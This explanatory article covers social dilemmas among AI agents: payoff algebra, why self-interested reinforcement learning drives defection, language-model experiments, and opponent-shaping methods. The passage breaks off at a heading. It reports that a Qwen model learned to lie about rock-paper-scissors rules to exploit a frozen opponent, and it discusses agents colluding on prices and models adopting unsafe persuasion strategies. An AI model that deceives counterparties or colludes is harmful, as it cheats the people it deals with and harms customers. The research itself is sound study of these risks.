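# Will AI agents with different goals cooperate in social dilemmas?

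## Social dilemmas and why AI agents are expected to meet them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if all do so than if all show restraint. In the standard example, any one boat earns more by taking more fish from a shared lake, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses. Cooperating means taking the action that serves the group even though it is worse for oneself, and defecting means taking the action that serves only oneself. Social scientists and biologists have studied these dilemmas among people, states and animals for decades. Computer scientists now study them among AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of these agents run on large language models. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

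The argument that AI agents will run into social dilemmas has five steps.

1. People and firms are handing more tasks to agents. This is already happening.
2. The agents serve different principals. This is happening too, though it is hard to establish how often one party's agent deals with another party's agent.
3. The principals' goals partly conflict, the way a buyer's and a seller's do. No forecast is needed here, since the conflict is older than the software.
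4. Some of the encounters between agents will therefore be social dilemmas. A few real cases come close. The rest is forecast.
5. Developers train agents one at a time, and that does not prepare them for such encounters. The first half describes current practice. The second half rests on experiments.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that well-behaved agents won't make the conflict between their principals go away. An agent that serves its principal faithfully also takes on that principal's rivalries, so agents loyal to a buyer and a seller still bargain against each other over price. Their low-stakes example is a digital assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it,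 nobody can get a table.

### How often agents already deal with each other

AI agents are spreading. Wilson (2026), in *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, describes a wallet feature that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Agents use it to help ChatGPT users choose products and complete purchases. Meta launched a consumer agent, Muse, on September 8, and according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026), such agents are getting access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts.

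An AI agent that calls a business may now sometimes reach another AI agent. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot phones businesses for its paying subscribers, waits on hold and negotiates bills, and that businesses have put AI agents on their own customer service lines. In June 2026, Mastercard introduced a service that lets agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

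AI agents are used unevenly across fields, though. In February 2026 Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' calls to outside tools through its public interface, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A coding agent mostly works on its principal's files, where it is unlikely to meet a rival's agent.

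There seems to be no published count of encounters between AI agents acting for different parties. The closest available evidence is payment data, which is easy to misread. Much of it concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of requesting it. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis for one blockchain, Base. The total number of x402 payments made by software there rose from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 percent of them were for less than ten cents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts 109.6 million x402 payments up to April 2026, worth about $15 million in total, after excluding the test and sham transactions that Visa's analysts could identify.

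Many of the payers may not be agents, because a script that runs on a timer leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million of x402 payments since May 2025. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, of which 0.6 to 7.5 percent, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, looked like the work of agents. The test classifies an agent that keeps buying one service at one price as a script, so it may undercount agents. Even so, the sums are small, and a program that pays a posted price to a web server isn't really dealing with another party's agent.

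Agents with different owners meet in large numbers on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though little is at stake in its comment threads. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) counted 167,963 registered agents and 232,813 comments there in January and February 2026, and by April *Superminds Test* (2026) reported more than two million agents.

The closest thing to a real market between agents was an experiment Anthropic ran in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would like to sell and buy, and each employee's agent then got a $100 budget and haggled in the office chat without human sign-off. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later brought in the actual goods. The conflict of goals was visible in the prices. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, two of which mixed a strong model with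 a weaker one. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. However, this was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make it especially competitive.

Expert assessments have changed less than the product launches would suggest. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare". Eighteen months later Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) still described true multiagent systems as in their infancy, while predicting that interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those between humans. In late 2026 the infrastructure for such encounters exists and has had some early use. The forecast that they will become common, with large sums at stake, looks fairly safe, given that Visa, Mastercard and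 OpenAI are all building for it.

### The crawlers that overloaded code hosts

The first real example of the pattern involves crawlers, programs much simpler than AI agents that fetch web pages automatically. AI companies use them to collect training text, and by early 2025 crawlers were knocking small code-hosting sites offline. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to introduce social dilemmas. Each crawler's operator gains by downloading the code, but the site can serve only so many requests. When many crawlers download at full speed, the site goes down and nobody can get the code, including the operators.

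SourceHut, one of these hosts, publicly logged a 336-hour incident that began in January 2025, and it blocked several entire cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's (SourceHut, 2025). In March it added a check that makes some visitors' browsers solve a small computational puzzle before a page will load (SourceHut, 2025). Neither measure kept the crawlers out permanently. *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025) records another disruption on Christmas Eve, and in June 2026 SourceHut (2026) reported that crawlers had again got past its defences and that it had switched off large parts of its web service to keep the rest running. The open-source projects GNOME, KDE and Fedora had similar trouble with their own code hosts. According to Fudzilla, Fedora's administrators at one point blocked all of Brazil. In a post on the Linux kernel project's social server, Ryabitsev-Prime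 listed "overscraping" alongside overfishing and overgrazing.

The comparison with fishing is good but imperfect, because a boat that empties the lake has no fish next year, while a crawler that has already copied a site loses much less when the site goes down. The heaviest losses fall on the host and its ordinary users, who aren't crawling anything. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault of SourceHut (2025) describes such losses, estimating that fending off crawlers took between 20 and 100 percent of his time in any given week. He says they ignored robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch, and spread their requests over tens of thousands of addresses to pass as ordinary visitors. He calls this evasion malicious, though Piche and colleagues call the overload accidental.

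If DeVault is right, the operators were mostly shifting the burden of their crawling onto others. They face a dilemma among themselves only to the extent that the crawling also harms them, through blocked networks, puzzles that must be solved to enter a site, and pages that no longer load. It does harm them, since a careful crawler now meets the same barriers as a reckless one. The dilemma is more among the firms that run the crawlers than among the crawlers themselves, which are presumably fairly simple scripts.

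Anthropic has since observed a similar jam among language-model agents that it asked to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic attributes this to conformity, because copies of one model tend to choose the same plan at the same time, so the jam is not clear evidence of selfishness either.

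### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the problem to two players and two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma each player decides to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The name comes from a story in which the police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. The payoffs are these:

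| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one more point either way, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. It is still better by one point when A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability p, A can expect 2p points from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

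A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If one player switches to cooperation while the other still defects, that player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 instead of 2. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for every player. Here, both players get 1, although both would get 2 by cooperating.

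The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. When the game repeats, it also helps if steady cooperation earns each player more than taking turns exploiting each other. This is true with these payoffs, because each player earns 4 points from two rounds of mutual cooperation and 3 from two rounds of taking turns.

### Repetition, larger groups and learning

Many dealings are repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round and can base each choice on what happened earlier. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did last. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each. A player who always defects gets only 12 against tit-for-tat (3 in the first round, then 1 in each of the other nine). The tit-for-tat player gets 9 in that match, slightly less than the 10 it would have earned by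 always defecting too. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium if players give later rounds enough weight, but everybody always defecting remains an equilibrium as well.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Say four players have 10 points each and can put any amount into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and splits equally among them. If all four put in everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends with 20. If one keeps its 10 points while the others put in everything, the pot grows from 30 to 60, everyone receives 15, and the free rider ends with 25. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so a player always ends with more by keeping it. When everyone reasons this way, they all stay at 10. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is larger than one and smaller than the number of players. The crawler case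 is similar, except that players take from a shared resource instead of contributing to one.

All this describes what would pay. Whether an AI agent does what pays depends on its training, and an important part of that is reinforcement learning: training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. An agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts, a reward comes back, and in a common version of the method an algorithm compares the total reward from that attempt with the average of similar attempts. If the attempt did better than average, the algorithm adjusts the policy so that those actions become more likely. If it did worse, they become less likely. Over many attempts this pushes the policy towards a higher expected return, which researchers write as

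E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's own rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

That formula doesn't include anyone else's reward. Piche and colleagues point out that developers train today's agents from a single-agent perspective, as if other agents were a fixed part of the environment. An agent trained this way is a naive learner. This assumption is harmless when the environment is fixed, but a co-player (another agent or person in the same game) may also be learning, so its behaviour can keep changing, partly in response to what the agent does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the co-player does, so training pushes the agent towards defection. When Piche and colleagues trained language models this way, the models became greedy. Hammond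 and colleagues similarly criticise developers for testing only one system at a time.

### Failing to coordinate, failing to cooperate, and colluding

Many failures between agents don't involve a social dilemma. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether outsiders want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

They use the term "miscoordination" for cases where agents have the same goal but fail to coordinate their actions. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they rank all outcomes identically, so two agents pursuing a prize that only one can win do not. They demonstrated miscoordination with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They fine-tuned one copy on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. Even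 though they had the same goal, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning.

As Piche and colleagues use the term, conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but overlap, as they do in social dilemmas. An outcome counts as conflict if another outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war. In the payoff table, mutual defection is conflict because both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The outcome in which one player gets 3 and the other gets 0 is not conflict, because any change that helps the exploited player leaves the defector worse off. An agent that cooperates with everybody and is exploited would therefore avoid conflict by this definition but serve its principal badly. Piche and colleagues deal with that case through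 a separate requirement, robustness against exploitation, which says that an agent should stop cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is not cooperating.

Collusion is cooperation within a group that harms people outside it. Suppose two sellers use agents to set their prices. The agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Customers are better off if the agents defect. The payoff table includes only the players, so it isn't enough to determine whether cooperation is good overall.

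The distinction also affects what to expect from better models. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as agents improve at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals and more capable agents may make the outcome worse. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, there is nothing to cooperate about.

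### Four views of what agents will do

Researchers disagree about how agents will behave in a real dilemma, though one person can hold several of the main views.

- Agents trained for their own reward will defect, because training that treats co-players as fixed rewards them for it.
- Agents can learn to cooperate by adapting to each other, since an agent that takes its co-player's learning into account can act so that the co-player learns to cooperate as well.
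- Cooperation depends on enforceable rules, such as contracts with penalties, that make it pay even for selfish parties.
- Cooperation among AI agents can harm everyone else, so more of it is not always something to aim for.

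## The view that agents trained for their own reward will defect

Researchers who expect AI agents to defect argue that ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to each agent separately, makes cooperation a little rarer with every update, even in an agent that starts out cooperative. They don't assume that anyone will build a selfish AI on purpose. Simple algebra shows this decline for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

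### The gradient in a single round

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. With the payoffs in the table above, the agent can expect

2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p

points. The gradient is the rate at which this number changes as the agent's policy changes, and here it is −1. Raising p by 0.1 costs the agent 0.1 points, whatever q is. The co-player's behaviour matters more to the agent than its own, since raising q by 0.1 brings the agent 0.2 points. But training adjusts only the agent's own p.

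Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the naive learner's update as

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' adjustable parameters, V₁ is the first agent's expected return and δ is the step size. The formula holds θ₂ fixed, and the co-player's formula does the same with θ₁. Each update would help the agent that makes it if the other agent stood still, but the two together hurt both. If both agents cooperate 80 percent of the time, each expects 1.8 points. Once both have dropped to 20 percent, each expects 1.2.

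An agent trained on the sum of both agents' points learns to cooperate instead. The sum is 2 + p + q, so the agent gains by cooperating more, again whatever the co-player does. The same learning method therefore produces cooperators or defectors depending on whether the reward is the sum or the agent's own points.

In some dilemmas, the slope depends on q, the probability that the co-player cooperates. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting: greed, when exploiting a cooperator earns more points than mutual cooperation, and fear, when mutual defection earns more than being exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains one point whether the co-player cooperates or defects, so the slope doesn't depend on q. Leibo and colleagues also count the stag hunt as a social dilemma,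 although it has fear without greed. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, for 4 points each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 points if the other waits for the stag and 1 if both hunt hares, while waiting alone earns nothing. The slope is 2q − 1, so training makes an agent more cooperative when its co-player cooperates more than half the time.

An agent's initial chance of cooperating can therefore affect what it learns. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) started learners with a 25 percent chance of cooperating in several such games. They learned to defect with high probability unless an outside planner added rewards and punishments. The argument for defection is strongest in games where both greed and fear are present.

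### Why naive learners miss cooperation in the repeated game

Repeating the game should make cooperation easier to sustain. If both players use grim trigger, they cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. A player who defects gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so defecting leaves the player worse off if γ, the weight on the next round, is above one half. Reinforcement learning often uses values of 0.9 or more. Cooperative equilibria therefore exist at these values, but naive learners still tend not to reach them.

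A simple case shows why. Say the co-player cooperates with probability a after the agent has cooperated and with probability b after the agent has defected, while the agent's own later choices stay as they are. Cooperating now costs the agent one point. It also raises the chance of the co-player's cooperation in the next round by a − b, and that cooperation is worth two points. So cooperation pays only if

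2γ(a − b) > 1

With γ at 0.9, cooperating is worth it only if the difference between a and b is more than about 0.56. Against tit-for-tat the difference is 1, so cooperating is clearly worth it. An untrained co-player that acts more or less at random hardly reacts to what the agent does, so the difference is close to 0 and the first updates push the agent towards defection. The co-player has no reason to start reacting either, because answering cooperation with cooperation loses it a point each time and it gets nothing back from an agent that isn't reacting yet. Both a and b fall, and the difference between them stays small. Once both agents nearly always defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1.

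Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) write in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction than mutual cooperation, meaning that learning ends there from more starting points. They tested this under conditions that should have favoured cooperation. Their agents remembered the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and began each game as if both had just cooperated. The game had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. People can find cooperative strategies in similar conditions, but the agents cooperated reliably only at a setting where cooperating was the better action in every round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

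Foerster and colleagues removed sampling error by giving naive learners the exact gradient. Pairs of these learners still earned about the payoff for mutual defection, so sampling error doesn't explain the result.

### From lookup tables to video games

Experiments on this question date back to Sandholm and Crites (1996), who studied Q-learning in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Most research on reinforcement learning at the time involved either one agent or several with the same interests. Sandholm and Crites varied how long the agents kept exploring and how they stored their estimates. Later researchers, including Piche and colleagues, cite the study as early evidence that small networks trained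 this way drift towards always defecting.

In most real dilemmas, defecting is not a single action, and an agent has to learn how to do it. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in a game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples for one point each, and either can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while if it hits twice. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where removal lasted a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always went up.

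Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were also more aggressive, although in the theory of repeated games patience makes cooperation possible. This is probably because removing a rival brings a reward only afterwards, when the agent can collect apples without competition. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey and earn more if both are near it at the capture. Agents with larger neural networks hunted alone less often in Wolfpack, but in Gathering they fired their beams at rivals more often. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to difficulty, since hunting together is harder than hunting alone and aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. Which behaviour agents learn first depends partly on which is easier to learn, and in games like Gathering peaceful behaviour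 is easier.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in a game called Coins. An agent gets a point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Agents trained on their own points picked up coins of both colours and averaged 2 points per game against each other. Agents trained on the sum of both players' points left each other's coins alone and averaged 68. This result is weak evidence about repeated play, because the agents saw only the current board. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that players can't sustain cooperation in this game without some memory of what the other player did.

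### Naive training of language models

Language models might have been more cooperative than other agents trained for their own reward. They learn from human writing, which contains plenty about fairness and probably about the prisoner's dilemma, and developers then train them to follow social norms. Piche and colleagues built three ten-round games to test whether these habits survive when the models are trained for their own reward.

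The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Descriptions of this game were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers removed its name and called the two actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. The players say at the same time how many of each kind they want. If their claims for a kind add up to more than ten, they split the ten items in proportion to their claims.

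Trust-and-Split has only ten coins but adds conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then makes its claim. Players can lie about their hands, but both see the hands and claims before the next round.

The splitting rule makes Trust-and-Split a prisoner's dilemma in disguise. Call a player generous if it claims all the coins when it has the winning hand and none when it doesn't, and greedy if it always claims all of them. If each player has the winning hand half the time and both know the hands, the average points per round are:

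| | B is generous | B is greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is generous | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 52.5 |
| A is greedy | A gets 52.5, B gets 25 | A gets 27.5, B gets 27.5 |

Choosing greed raises a player's own score by only 2.5 points, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other player's score by 25. An agent trained on its own reward still has a reason to become greedy, because its reward doesn't include the other player's loss.

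Piche and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model played against itself. The algorithm ran groups of games with the same random draws and made a move more likely if the agent's score from that move on was above the group's average.

Every model in every game ended at about the payoff for mutual greed. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them began above that level, so they were cooperating at least some of the time, and then drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models improved for a while before they collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The evidence that training destroyed an existing cooperative habit is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, because some of the models never cooperated much in the splitting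 games.

By the end of training, very little cooperation remained. In Trust-and-Split, the trained Qwen agents averaged 27.5 points against each other, the same as two greedy players. They had learned to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins. In Split No-Comm, agents claimed as much as they could of every item, including items worth more to the other player.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents by the same method on the sum of both players' points. These agents averaged 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. So the game wasn't too hard for the model, and the algorithm could produce cooperation when the reward included the other player's points. When these cooperators played the agents trained on their own points, their score fell to 17.5, while their opponents got 50.6, barely more than the cooperators had earned with each other.

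Self-play or the disguised labels might have caused the collapse. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used neither. It trained two separate copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions openly labelled C and D. In games of 20 rounds, both learned to defect and averaged 1 point per round. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so this experiment adds little evidence about models that reason before they act.

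### Exploiting a model that doesn't learn

A greedy agent can do well against a trusting one, even though two greedy agents do badly against each other. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they did not train. The Qwen agent did poorly at first but began to win after roughly 50 training steps, and its lead kept growing as its score rose and its opponent's fell. This was the average result over three training runs.

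Its technique included lying about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, using its reasoning for arithmetic and not considering that the other player might be lying. The agents trained in self-play had been honest about their hands, so the lying seems to have come from having an opponent that believed it.

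The same kind of lie worked on GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, after about 150 training steps, although cost limited that test to one run. Both deceived models ran at low reasoning effort, and both are now old. A stronger model with more time to reason would probably not be fooled about which hand wins. But in a negotiation over freight rates or a used car, the other side often can't check what it is told as easily as it can check the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

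This result is a bigger problem for deployed agents than the collapse in self-play, because many firms will use a fixed model to deal with customers and suppliers. Anyone who can practise against that model has a reason to train an agent that beats it.

### How firmly training leads to defection

The gradient pushes towards defection in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, but its size depends on how often the agent already cooperates. In a standard setup, a logistic function of the agent's parameter θ gives its probability of cooperating, p, and the slope of its expected reward with respect to θ is −p(1 − p). The size of this slope is 0.25 when the agent cooperates half the time and about 0.01 when it cooperates 99 percent of the time. An agent that almost never defects rarely discovers what defecting would earn. A strong habit of cooperating therefore greatly slows the shift towards defection,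 but doesn't reverse it.

The training settings also did little to preserve the models' original habits. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that developers usually penalise a language model during reinforcement learning for moving far from its original outputs. Piche and colleagues set this penalty to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.001 in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma they also added a small bonus for varied choices, which keeps defection among the choices the models try. A heavier penalty might have preserved more cooperation while reducing learning of any kind.

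Some naive learners do learn to cooperate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved this for copies of a Q-learner that share one set of reward estimates and remember only the previous round. If the estimates start out optimistic enough, the agents move from mutual defection to a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players did the same thing and defects otherwise. Mutual defection earns less than the agents estimated, so their estimate for defecting falls until it is below their estimate for cooperating. Because the copies share their estimates, they usually switch together, which avoids the low reward for cooperating alone.

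The proof by Bertrand and colleagues requires γ to be larger than the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. That ratio is (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1 in the table used here and (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 in the game that Piche and colleagues used. Since γ is always below 1, the proof doesn't apply to either game. It does show that selfish learners can reach outcomes other than mutual defection when the temptation to defect is weaker.

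The most serious counterexample comes from Google. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the game, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. One of the two training methods was plain independent reinforcement learning, which produces defectors elsewhere. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the opponent or removed the fixed strategies, the agents went back to mutual defection.

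The inequality from the repeated game suggests a reason. An agent that has to work out whom it is playing learns to react to the other's moves, and cooperating with a co-player that reacts can increase an agent's own reward. But the opponents have to differ enough. When Piche and colleagues made half the opponents in naive training earlier versions of the same agent, all three games still ended in greedy play. The behavior of naive learners thus depends heavily on whom they train with. Weis and colleagues worked with small networks, and it is an open question whether the varied text that language models learn from has the same effect as the random opponents in that study. The collapse of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models is some evidence that it doesn't.

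### Game scores and commercial training

Two-player games with a score after every round differ greatly from how most language models are trained. In the usual method, as Garcia Segura and colleagues describe it, each response is a separate episode with its own reward, so there is no co-player to exploit. Piche and colleagues also told each agent to maximise its total points over the whole game. A customer service agent has vaguer instructions, and the gains it makes for its principal may take months to show up.

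Ordinary training may still make models less cooperative. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In one game, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to give the other two a benefit worth 2.4 times as much in total. When the models could see the last forty rounds, those that had only learned to predict text cooperated 54 percent of the time. That rate fell to 16 percent after fine-tuning on examples and 12 percent after the last stage.

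This result fits the prediction of defection but not the mechanism behind it. Most of the drop came when the models were trained to imitate examples, before they were rewarded for their own success, so the gradient worked out above can't have caused it. The starting figure may also overstate how cooperative the untrained models were. They paid 54 percent of the time even when the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, which looks more like indifference to the payoffs than a habit of cooperating. Part of the drop Liu and colleagues measured may therefore reflect models learning to take the payoffs into account.

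*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models trained with rewards closer to those of a business, for winning over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. As the models got better at winning, their behaviour got worse, and in some cases they adopted plainly unsafe strategies. Two ways of learning from the audience's reactions had similar effects on misbehaviour on average, though the effects varied between models and tasks. The harm falls on the audience as well as on competitors, so this isn't quite defection in a two-player game. But the cause is similar, because the reward counts success with the audience and leaves out the harm to other people.

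A firm that trains a sales or purchasing agent on the money it brings in would be using much the same reward. The agent would probably learn against simulated customers or a fixed copy of someone else's model. The experiment here closest to that setup is the one in which a small Qwen model learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B.

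## The view that agents can learn to cooperate by adapting to each other

A naive learner updates as if its co-player will not change. That assumption is correct for a frozen model such as GPT-OSS-120B, and the Qwen agent benefited from it, but it is false when the co-player is also learning. Researchers who expect agents to learn cooperation think this mistake, more than selfishness, drives naive learners into mutual defection. They propose agents that still maximise only their own reward, but whose training takes into account how their behaviour changes what the co-player learns. This approach is usually called opponent shaping. In a repeated game, it gives a selfish agent good reason to teach its co-player to cooperate.

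### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues started this line of work with a learning rule called LOLA, for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return against the co-player's current policy. A LOLA agent increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected return after the co-player has taken one naive learning step, Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of that step. For small steps, this adds one term to the naive update:

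θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much a change in the co-player's policy affects the agent's expected return. The factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much a change in the agent's policy affects the direction in which the co-player learns.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the new term is zero because the co-player's gradient is −1 whatever the agent does. LOLA agents would therefore defect, as naive learners do.

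Repetition gives the agent some influence. Suppose it cooperates with probability a after the co-player has cooperated and with probability b after the co-player has defected, while the co-player cooperates in a share q of the rounds. If later rounds count as much as early ones, the co-player averages

1 + 2b + [2(a − b) − 1]q

points, and its gradient is 2(a − b) − 1. The agent can now make cooperation more attractive to the co-player by raising a or lowering b. Say a, b and q all start at one half. The naive gradient is −0.5 for both a and b, so a naive learner becomes less cooperative after either move. The LOLA term adds 4η to the gradient for a and subtracts 4η from the gradient for b. With η at 0.25 the totals are +0.5 and −1.5, so the agent answers cooperation with more cooperation and defection with less, which leads towards tit-for-tat. Once the difference between a and b is above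 one half, the co-player's own selfish learning starts to favour cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule over 50 training runs with exact gradients. Pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 points per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94, after adding three points to each average to match the payoff table used here. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent, compared with 21 percent for the naive learners.

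They also paired the two kinds of learner, which shows what a developer would gain by switching:

| | B learns naively | B uses LOLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A learns naively | A gets 1.01, B gets 1.01 | A gets 1.46, B gets 1.72 |
| A uses LOLA | A gets 1.72, B gets 1.46 | A gets 1.96, B gets 1.96 |

A and B each do better with LOLA, whichever of the two learning rules the other uses. So the choice between the rules is not a social dilemma, even though the game itself is one. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes that the co-player also uses LOLA, earned 1.83 against an ordinary LOLA agent. Ordinary LOLA earns 1.96 against the same opponent, so there was no sign of an arms race toward more elaborate learning rules.

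LOLA needs a lot of information, though. In these tests, each agent had access to the other's parameters. In Coins, where agents can take coins of the other's colour, LOLA agents with this access picked up their own colour about 80 percent of the time. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its moves. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, and Piche and colleagues point out that this rules it out for language models.

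LOLA also has a conceptual problem, because it assumes a naive co-player, which is wrong whenever both sides use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. It is odd that two agents with false beliefs about each other end up cooperating, and the best explanation so far involves extortion.

### How extortion works

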